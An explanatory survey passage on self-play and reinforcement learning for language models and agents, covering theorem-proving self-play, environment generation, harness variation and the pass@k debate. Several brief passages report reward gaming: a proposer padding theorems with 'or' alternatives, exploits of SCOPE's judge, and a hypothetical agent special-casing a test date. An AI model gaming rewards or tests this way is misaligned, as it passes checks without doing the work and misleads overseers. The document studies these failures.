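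Kwan and colleagues also varied the size of the model that graded answers. Using one with 4 billion or 32 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) changed the final average by less than a point. Using the 4-billion model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has the strictest verification of these systems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, so it is rewarded only for valid proofs. DeepMind used a language model to translate human mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. When a problem was especially hard, a Gemini model wrote many variants of it, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,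 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed up to three days for some of them.

| System | Judge | Base model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | About 10 points higher on average in coding and mathematics |
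| R-Zero | Majority vote among the solver's answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.5 points higher in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning |
| SPIRAL | Result of a zero-sum game | Qwen3-4B-Base | More than 8 points higher in both, after training on Kuhn poker alone |
| SCOPE | Criteria written and applied by a frozen copy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | From 24.4 to 34.8 on open-ended tasks |
| AlphaProof | Lean proof checker | DeepMind's own proof network | Three of six Olympiad problems |

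These results can't be used to rank the judges, because the tests and base models differ. Some of the gains may also come from learning to answer in the expected format. For this reason, Kwan and colleagues leave out the first iteration when they analyse what their solver learned. Their comparison with ordinary training is more informative. They trained the same three base models on about 9,000 prompts prepared by other researchers, with the same frozen model as the grader. SCOPE scored slightly higher than this training on two of the models (34.8 against 33.4, and 43.1 against 41.5) and slightly lower on the third (38.5 against 39.0). The tasks the models set themselves were about as useful as the prepared ones, at least over three short iterations.

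### How the proposer collapses

Longer runs have tended to plateau. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how the proposer is trained. Earlier methods generally reward it based only on the solve rate, and over a long run it learns to write moderately difficult problems that teach the solver nothing. Most earlier experiments were too short for this to become obvious.

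To study it, they tried to get a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, has 7 billion parameters and had already been trained extensively on Lean proofs with reinforcement learning. In each round, the proposer wrote one easier, related theorem for each unsolved target. The solver made eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and the Lean checker tested whether each proof was valid.

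The proposer's reward for difficulty was 1 − s, so a solve rate of 0.25 earned 0.75 and a solve rate of 0.5 earned 0.5. Problems that the solver never solved earned nothing, and neither did the easiest 30% of the batch. This rule favours harder problems than the one in the earlier table, but neither rule depends on the problems' content.

When the researchers used only this reward, the proposer learned to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Such a statement is true if any one alternative is true, so the proposer could adjust the difficulty by hiding a provable claim among irrelevant ones, without adding anything worth learning. Eventually, over 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of them, but the extra training data did not help it with the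 targets.

### What the guide adds

The remedy in self-guided self-play is a third copy of the model, called the guide, which scores each new theorem:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions, and 0 otherwise. The guide score is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4, or if the formula gives a negative number. The proposer's reward is the guide score times the difficulty reward, which the trainer then rescales within each batch.

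Suppose a theorem would help directly with its target (relevance 4), has a single clear conclusion (complexity 0) and contains no unnecessary assumptions. Its guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. With a solve rate of 0.25, it earns 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 before rescaling. If the proposer put the same claim among several unrelated alternatives, complexity would rise to at least 3 and the theorem would earn nothing.

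With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets throughout the run. For one target about side lengths, the proposer wrote a version that assumed a particular ordering of the lengths, which is a natural case to prove before the full result. The solver also tended to train on more of a target's related theorems as it came closer to proving that target, as one would expect if those theorems were useful.

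Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Without the guide, and with a proposer that never trains | Better than plain reinforcement learning, but worse than both versions above |
| Without the guide, and with a proposer that never sees the targets | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

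Showing the proposer the unsolved targets evidently matters more than the guide does. A proposer that never trains, like the one in AlphaProof, avoids collapse, but the solver soon masters the kinds of problem the proposer writes. SCOPE had the same difficulty when Kwan and colleagues froze its proposer after the first iteration, which reduced the gain over the next two iterations from 3.4 points to 0.8.

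The solver can also collapse into giving nearly identical answers on every attempt at a problem. This happened when Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a widely used training method similar to GRPO. Most problems then had a solve rate of either 0 or 1, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning. In the main runs, they avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

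### The fitted ceiling and the larger model

The ceilings in the table come from fitting a curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of attempts the model has generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the share the curve approaches as C grows without limit. The curve is halfway from R₀ to A when C equals C_mid, and B sets how sharply it rises. For the full method, A is 67.1%, which is 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, A had a standard deviation of 1.1%. The guide's advantage of 1.6 points is therefore weak evidence of a higher ceiling, although the guided version was ahead at every point in the actual run.

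If the curve is right, about a third of the theorems would remain unproved however long the training continued. Some may be impossible to prove, because software translated them from ordinary mathematics and another language model screened the translations for faults. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that self-play of this kind has no limit, because the self-play moved the plateau without removing it.

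Plain reinforcement learning had failed to solve 1,346 of the targets after 4 million attempts. Self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. This suggests that the intermediate theorems helped solve problems that were otherwise too hard, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts only problems that plain reinforcement learning had failed on and gives self-guided self-play twice as many attempts.

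The 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the target theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost a hundred times as large. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem (pass@4), while the smaller one trained on these same theorems for about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each per round. It was credited with a theorem if any of those roughly 1,600 attempts succeeded. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed list of problems with enough computing, but not that it is better at proving theorems in general, since all the solve rates are for theorems it was training on.

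People supplied both the targets and the checker. The theorems came from a collection of human mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, and Lean checked the proofs. The researchers wrote the guide's scoring rules by hand, after repeatedly reading the proposer's output and noting its flaws. They then trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the required format only about half the time. The guide stays fixed during self-play, and Bailey and colleagues expect it would have to learn too before the method could solve the hardest problems.

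### Pretraining on generated programs

All of these systems start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two networks whose weights are random. One network, the proposer, writes short programs, and a computer runs them. The other, the learner, is trained to predict each next byte of the output. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and any text, image or sound file is a sequence of bytes.) The learner trains only on what the programs produce, with no human data.

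The programs use a tiny language with eight basic instructions, such as moving along a strip of memory, adding 1 to a cell and repeating a loop, plus ten shortcuts for common combinations. Apart from limits on memory and running time, the language can express any computation. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the proposer can start by writing random programs.

A reward for difficulty would fail here because programs can read random bytes. A program that mixes them into its output is very hard to predict but, like television static, teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the learner has recently been learning:

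reward = | ⟨ g, P · (θ_past − θ_now) ⟩ |

θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights from halfway through the training so far. The gradient g describes how the learner's error in predicting the program's output would change with each weight. P rescales each weight by the typical size of its updates, and the angle brackets mean multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum the products.

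Suppose a learner has only two weights, and we ignore P. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 3 and the second has not changed, so θ_past − θ_now is (−3, 0).

- Program A continues a pattern that the learner has partly learned. Its gradient is (−0.5, 0), which means that raising the first weight further would reduce the error. The reward is 1.5.
- Program B produces noise. Its gradient is large but points elsewhere, say (0, 0.9), so the reward is 0.
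- Program C produces a pattern that the learner has mastered. Its gradient is (0, 0), and the reward is again 0.

The researchers tested this reward on small learners with about a million parameters and measured the learners' error on web text in bits per byte. Treating all 256 byte values as equally likely gives an error of 8 bits. Learners trained on random programs reached 7.75, and those trained with the full method reached 5.34. Shuffling the rewards among the programs raised the error to 5.96. Rewarding the actual drop in error after each update, a seemingly more direct measure of progress, gave 7.40.

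The proposer found programs with recognisable structure surprisingly early. By round 512, it had written one that outputs the Fibonacci sequence, which the researchers estimate would take random sampling more than 53,000 rounds. The learner also became able to learn simple rules, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input, without further changes to its weights.

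### Scaling without natural data

The larger experiments measured how the learner's error on text, images, music, speech, DNA and code fell with more computing. For each kind of data, the researchers fitted a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is now the amount of computing, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the error above E. Earlier studies that trained directly on text found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099. For code, the exponent was about 0.12 for self-play and 0.17 for direct training.

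Models with similar exponents can still perform differently. The exponent measures how quickly the error approaches E, and Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher for a model that has never seen natural data. Program output can't teach such a model who wrote a particular book, for example. They interpret the result as evidence that some of what a model learns from natural data is general structure, such as repetition and nesting, which it can learn from program output alone.

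A comparison with a narrower source of data supports this interpretation. Learners trained on sequences from randomly generated grammars did better than self-play on text and code, where grammar-like structure is common, but self-play did much better on images, music and speech. The researchers also started ordinary training from a self-play learner with 24.4 million parameters. It converged after 320 million bytes of audio data, compared with 496 million when starting from random weights. Its lead had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison excludes the computing used for self-play.

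"Zero data" refers only to what the networks trained on. The researchers chose important settings, including the learning rates, the batch size and how strongly to keep the proposer close to random programs, by finding which gave the lowest average error on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaks some information about the data, though far less than training on it would. The results on images and speech don't have this problem, because neither was used to choose the settings. The largest learner had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the trend would continue in models of useful size.

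### A single hard problem without a verifier

Yoshiyama and colleagues use self-play for a more practical purpose, to prepare a model for one difficult programming problem when there are no similar problems to train on and no reliable way to check a solution. The model writes problems that resemble the target, trains on them, and then attempts the target.

In one example, the target problem gives a list of numbers and a group size K. For each number, the program must find the largest possible greatest common divisor of a group of K numbers that includes it. The proposer set three easier problems, including one to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list. Practising these covers most of the ideas a solver needs for the target problem.

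The proposer writes a reference program for each new problem, then rewrites the problem's description to fit what the program does. Running the program on test inputs gives the expected outputs, and a solution counts as correct if it reproduces all of them. This makes the description and the expected outputs less likely to disagree, but it can't guarantee that the problem is relevant to the target.

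The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 28 competition problems, training it separately for each one. With no verifier to filter the answers, the share of correct solutions rose by 35 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came within the first ten training steps.

Through practice on related problems, self-play also changed which answers the model tended to produce, which voting can't do. Majority voting worked slightly better than self-play when the correct solution was already the model's most common one, but voting did much worse when the correct solution was only the second most common, and self-play overtook it.

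However, the researchers chose problems that the model already solved at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. Self-play barely improved its performance on the nine hardest, where it had succeeded in at most 10% of attempts. The method made the model more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve, so the result does not settle the wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

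### What each method still takes from outside

All of these loops depend on something outside the model. Even the method "without a verifier" needs a Python interpreter for its practice problems, and the researchers needed an answer key to select the targets and measure the gain.

| Method | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained model, a Python interpreter and three question formats |
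| R-Zero | A pretrained model whose most common answer is usually right |
| SPIRAL | A pretrained model and the rules of the games |
| SCOPE | A pretrained model, Wikipedia, a search tool and hand-designed safeguards |
| AlphaProof | Human mathematics problems, Lean and a separate model to write variants |
| Self-guided self-play | A pretrained prover, target theorems, Lean and hand-written scoring rules |
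| Zero-data pretraining | A programming language, a hand-designed reward, and text and DNA for choosing settings |
| Test-time self-play | A pretrained model that sometimes solves the target, the target itself and a Python interpreter |

Some of these inputs require little ongoing human effort. Once written, a proof checker such as Lean can mark an unlimited number of proofs, so relying on one hardly limits how much a model can practise mathematics. It does limit which subjects the model can practise this way, because most human work has no equivalent of Lean. Bailey and colleagues point out that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly. Perfect checking may therefore be unnecessary. R-Zero and SCOPE both improved with imperfect judges, but R-Zero's answer key became less accurate with each iteration, and people had to find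 and block ways of exploiting SCOPE's judge.

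## How does reinforcement learning across many tasks train today's language agents?

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, so developers write a separate checker for each kind of task. They build each checker into an environment where a language model can use tools, such as a command line or a booking system, and train one model across thousands of tasks. A model that uses tools, usually over many steps, is called a language agent.

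### Inside one environment

Developers can build environments for software repair, for example, from work that people have already done. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people report bugs as "issues" and programmers submit fixes, often with tests to show that the fixes work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company mined millions of paired issues and fixes to build tens of thousands of environments.

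Suppose a repository contains a calendar library, and the issue complains that adding one month to 31 January crashes the program. The environment has four parts:

- The starting state is a copy of the repository from just before the fix, together with all the other software that the library needs.
- The tools let the agent run commands and edit files.
- The instruction is the text of the issue.
- The verifier is a set of tests. One adds a month to 31 January and checks the answer, and the others check that the rest of the library still works.

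In a rollout, the model writes reasoning and then a command, such as a search for the function that adds months. The environment runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. The model might reproduce the crash, edit the function, find that the edit broke something else, and try again. When it submits its work, the verifier runs the tests on the repository as the model left it. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

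DeepSeek tested each environment by applying the programmer's real fix. It kept the environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail. This catches faulty installations and tests unrelated to the issue, but it doesn't show that the tests are thorough. If the only new test uses 31 January, an agent could write a special case for that date and earn the full reward.

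Another piece of software, the harness, connects the model to the environment. It gives the model its standing instructions, describes the tools, passes the model's commands to them, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. The same model can work on the same bug through very different harnesses, and this difference matters a great deal for transfer.

### One GRPO update

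DeepSeek trains with GRPO, which many self-play systems also use. DeepSeek's version calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the calendar bug succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25.

Every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, A. The trainer then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all these tokens, of

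min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, as in the Diplomacy agents, and β sets the penalty for that movement.

In this example, ε is 0.2, each action is a single token, and the penalty is left out. One successful attempt began by reproducing the crash, an action the model had chosen with a probability of 0.10. Raising that probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12, where r is 1.2. A failed attempt began by editing the file immediately, which had a probability of 0.40. Lowering that probability helps only until it reaches 0.32. These limits stop a handful of attempts from changing the model drastically.

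The training method doesn't directly identify which step made an attempt succeed. If both successes and two of the failures began by reproducing the crash, the total push on that step is 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, so it becomes more likely. If all eight attempts began that way, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. (These sums assume attempts of equal length, because the method averages over the tokens in each attempt.) The method still pushes down sensible steps in failed attempts and pushes up wasted steps in successful ones, and these errors cancel out only over many groups.

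As in self-play, the model learns nothing when all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, although the developer has paid for them. The table shows how often this happens if the attempts are independent.

| Solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts get the same result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

The model can therefore learn, in principle, from a task it solves one time in a hundred, but more than nine in ten groups of attempts provide no training signal. Developers can discard such tasks or use a verifier that gives partial credit, so that two failed attempts can earn different rewards. Both approaches depend on the model's current ability, and a set of tasks that suits it today will gradually become too easy.

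### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

A developer with spare computing power could run more attempts at the calendar bug (trajectory scaling), add other bugs (task scaling), or build a different environment, such as a hotel booking system with its own tools (environment scaling). *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms and criticizes researchers for calling all three "environment scaling".

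Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its rules, which determine what actions are available, what each action changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test of success. An agent gets better at its existing tasks with more attempts, while training on more tasks helps it handle new goals under the same rules. They argue that an agent needs practice with many sets of rules before it can cope with unfamiliar ones.

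The rules must differ in a way that the agent could detect. For two environments E and E′, Zhang and colleagues define the difference as

d(E, E′) = the maximum, over all policies π in some set, of D( P(experience | π, E), P(experience | π, E′) )

where "experience" is the sequence of observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures the distance between two probability distributions. Moving the hotel system to a different database leaves d at 0 if every tool still behaves the same. If cancellations now require a manager's approval, any policy that tries to cancel a booking will notice, so d is greater than 0.

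This is a position paper, and its main claim needs support from experiments. But its distinction between tasks and environments is already useful for interpreting the numbers that developers publish. An agent trained on tens of thousands of code repositories works on nearly all of them with the same few tools, so most of the variety is in the tasks rather than the environments. The same was true of XLand, where the controls and physics never changed.

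### How developers make environments

DeepSeek published the number of agent tasks it used:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real repositories and tools | Existing material |
| Solving problems by writing code | 5,908 | Real programming notebook | Existing material |
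| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

The last row has only 5% of the tasks but probably most of the variety in rules, since its tasks come from 1,827 environments with tools made for them. A language model built these environments with very little human help. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it, and another to check the answer. The solving program could reach the database only through the tools, which ensured that an agent could do the task the same way. The model then made the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time.

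In one of the resulting tasks, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and cheaper hotels come with looser conditions. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check one, a combination DeepSeek deliberately looked for.

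Finally, DeepSeek ran its own model on the tasks and dropped any that the model failed in all 100 attempts. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a random sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded in 12% of single attempts, and the best competitor, GPT-5-Thinking, succeeded in 62%.

DeepSeek first uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trains a single model on the specialists' output. That model goes through one stage of reinforcement learning that combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences, which is meant to prevent it from forgetting one skill while it learns the next. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reinforcement learning used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

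*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a university project with a much smaller budget, generated complete environments in a similar way. It started with existing collections of tasks. A language model inferred what kind of system each task belonged to, such as a messaging service or a shop's order database, and then wrote that system as a Python program. To test the program, a second model made 100 requests, including deliberately faulty ones like deleting a file that doesn't exist, and a third judged whether the program responded correctly. *EnvScaler* discarded programs with a pass rate below 85%.

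This left 191 environments with about 19 tools each, for which the model wrote about 7,000 scenarios. The verifier checks the final state of the system against a list of conditions rather than comparing the agent's commands with a reference solution, because there may be many valid ways to do a task. The reward is the fraction of conditions that hold. If a task is to cancel one order and refund another, an agent that only cancels the first might earn half the reward.

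Language models wrote all of these checkers, so the checkers may contain mistakes. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by modifying environments that people have already built and keeping their original checkers. Despite the name, the software wraps the environment, not the model. In one household task, an agent must put a clean mug on a desk. The wrapper can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the room descriptions so that the agent has to look around more, or add a second job afterwards. A language model watches the agent's attempts, diagnoses a weakness, writes a modification that targets it, and tests the result on new attempts. It can also make a task easier, for example by washing the mug in advance. This is similar to what POET did with terrains, except that the changes are based on a written diagnosis instead of being random.

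Specialist companies also build copies of websites and office programs, pay experts to write tasks and grading rules, and sell the resulting environments to AI developers. Generating environments with a model costs far less than paying for skilled labour. Song and colleagues paid about $1 in model fees per environment, three quarters of it for testing, and about 6 cents per scenario, so their whole set would cost around $640 at those rates. But they acknowledge that their programs leave out things like delays and network faults, and may not match the business rules of real systems. Companies that sell environments presumably have to offer what a language model can't yet generate reliably, such as realistic work and verifiers that are hard to fool.

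### Evidence of transfer to new tools

Song and colleagues first trained models to imitate a stronger one in 140 of their generated environments, then applied reinforcement learning in the other 51. They tested the models on three benchmarks built by other researchers, which have different tools. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
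|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Multi-Turn (many tools over a long conversation) | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 |
| Tau-Bench (retail and airline customer service) | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| ACEBench-Agent (tasks with several steps or turns) | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 |

The model clearly learned something that works with unfamiliar tools, but imitation accounts for much of the gain. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning added 3 to 9 points for this model and less than 3 points on every benchmark for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model lost about a point on Tau-Bench when reinforcement learning followed imitation.

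Two further tests by Song and colleagues suggest that variety helps, although both used only imitation. In the first, a model trained on the half of the environments most similar to the benchmark scored about the same as one trained on the least similar half. In the second, scores rose with the number of environments, most steeply over the first 20 and more slowly after that. Whether reinforcement learning would produce the same curve is an open question.

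DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning more directly by taking its model from before this stage and training it only on the generated general tasks. The model improved considerably on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not used in training. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning had covered only code and web search, showed no such improvement. This supports Zhang and colleagues, because practice in many small environments with different tools helped where practice with the usual programming and search tools did not. It also suggests that skill gained in one demanding field doesn't automatically spread to others. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two models differed in more than their practice tasks.

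In the household tasks, the reinforcement learning results of Huang and colleagues also suggest that transfer has limits. With GRPO, a model trained on the modified tasks succeeded in 87.9% of new tasks of familiar types, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on the originals. On types of task that neither model had practised, it scored 88.8% against 89.6%. The modifications therefore helped with the kinds of task the agent had practised and did nothing measurable for the others. (The paper's most prominent figure, a gain of 9 points, comes from a different method, in which the model's weights stay fixed and it receives written advice extracted from earlier attempts.)

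### Changing the software around the model

Agents also have to cope with new harnesses, because customers run the same model in many programs. Bai, Song and colleagues tested this in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by changing the harness while keeping the tasks the same. They divided a harness into five components: the standing instructions, the tools' names and formats, the form of the tools' output, the handling of earlier context, and the procedure the agent must follow. They wrote three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, had meaningless names and included extra tools that did nothing.

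From these they chose 18 harnesses for training, so that any two versions of different components appear together in exactly two harnesses. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on 13,500 office-style tasks, with eight attempts per task, and compared them with models trained through a single harness. They tested all the models on new tasks through 18 unused combinations of the same components and through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, which none of the models had trained with. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

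| Model, tasks and harness | Untrained | Trained with 1 harness | Trained with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, office tasks, new combinations | 18.1 | 37.3 | 52.8 |
| 4B, office tasks, Claude Code | 33.9 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| 4B, professional workflows, Claude Code | 6.8 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| 30B, office tasks, new combinations | 34.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| 30B, office tasks, Claude Code | 37.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| 30B, mixed everyday tasks, Claude Code | 51.5 | 50.3 | 59.8 |

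In two of these cases, training through one harness left the model slightly worse under Claude Code than it had been before training. The larger model trained this way scored 59.8% on the office tasks in its own harness but only 48.1% on the same tasks in the new combinations. The model trained with 18 harnesses scored 59.6% and 58.6%. A developer who tests an agent only in the harness it trained with could therefore greatly overestimate what it has learned.

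More variety didn't always improve results. Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the chosen 18 with the same amount of computing, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. The training run allowed 4,800 groups of attempts, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only 20 with 243, so the model may have had too little practice with each of the 243. A random set of 18 also did worse than the balanced set. Three harnesses that together covered every version of every component gave most of the benefit.

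The new combinations are a fairly easy test, because the model had practised with every component separately. Claude Code is a stricter test, and training with 18 harnesses still beat training with one in every comparison there. Compared with the new combinations, the advantage was smaller on the office tasks and larger on the professional workflows. Training across harnesses made the agents much less dependent on one piece of software, but even the best of these small models failed at more than four in five of the professional workflows.

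### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

All these scores measure how often a model succeeds in one attempt. They can rise because the model has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it could previously do only now and then. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model's solve rate on a problem is p and its attempts are independent, then

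pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

| k | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
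| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both have many.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in practice when comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained versions solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

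A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model used valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely got right. The programming results agree, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

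"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more probable without creating new kinds of it, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The trained model still solved a narrower range of problems than the base model when its output was made more random to match the base model's variety. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) at every k tested. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so this doesn't tell us where its reasoning originally came from.

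The result is solid for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but these were fairly small, were trained on fixed sets of problems, and didn't have to act through tools over many turns. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment might change the outcome. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues for longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title and credits the curriculum.

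A curriculum might help because GRPO gets almost no training signal from a problem with a solve rate near zero. Training on a fixed set therefore mostly improves the model on problems it can already solve sometimes. If practice on easier, related problems lifts the solve rate from one in a million to one in twenty, ordinary training can raise it further. Self-guided self-play seemed to work like this in theorem proving, but that experiment compared two kinds of training and didn't give the untrained model the same number of attempts. DeepSeek's results can't settle the question either, because its filter kept only generated tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

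For agents, reliability and ability are harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.7%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the task in 37% of attempts. By the pass@k measure it has gained a new ability, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the true figures would be less extreme. Agents doing real work also rarely get 256 attempts, since they can't, for example, send a customer 256 versions of an email.

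## Could this training carry agents beyond human level outside games?

It is useful to make an agent more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, but the larger hope is for agents that can do what no person can. Self-play achieved this in Go, which has exact rules and an unambiguous result, and where a program can quickly play millions of games. Science, medicine and business offer few of these conditions, so developers would need to find substitutes.

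### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, make the best-known case that agents can exceed human level outside games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation is limited because developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and because no human data contains a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered yet. Any fixed method of generating extra data would also stop helping once the model outgrew it. In their view, an agent's own experience avoids these limits, because a better agent gets into new situations and learns from them. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

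Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers that no one has acted on yet. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because the agent can't benefit from a good strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. The taster's report is also a human opinion, but it could reward a recipe that every expert would have rejected on paper.

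An agent that maximised a single measurement would be a poor assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user later is. They also expect agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to plan with a learned model of how their actions affect the world.

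They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended, real-world ones. They expect this to change because agents can now use computers much as people do, and because reinforcement learning has started to work on open-ended reasoning. This is plausible, but their main examples of such reasoning come from mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check.

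### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from definitions, taking superhuman AI to mean a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Such a system must keep finding solutions that people would not have predicted, and people must be able to learn from those solutions to benefit from them. These requirements are the novelty and learnability conditions in their definition of open-endedness.

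They doubt that a model could learn this ability from a fixed body of text, because people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions developed. They accept that a sufficient dataset must exist in principle, since any superhuman system will have learned from a finite amount of data. But they think that nobody could collect it efficiently in advance, and that the system would do better to build its own dataset as scientists do, by proposing explanations, testing them and keeping the ones that survive.

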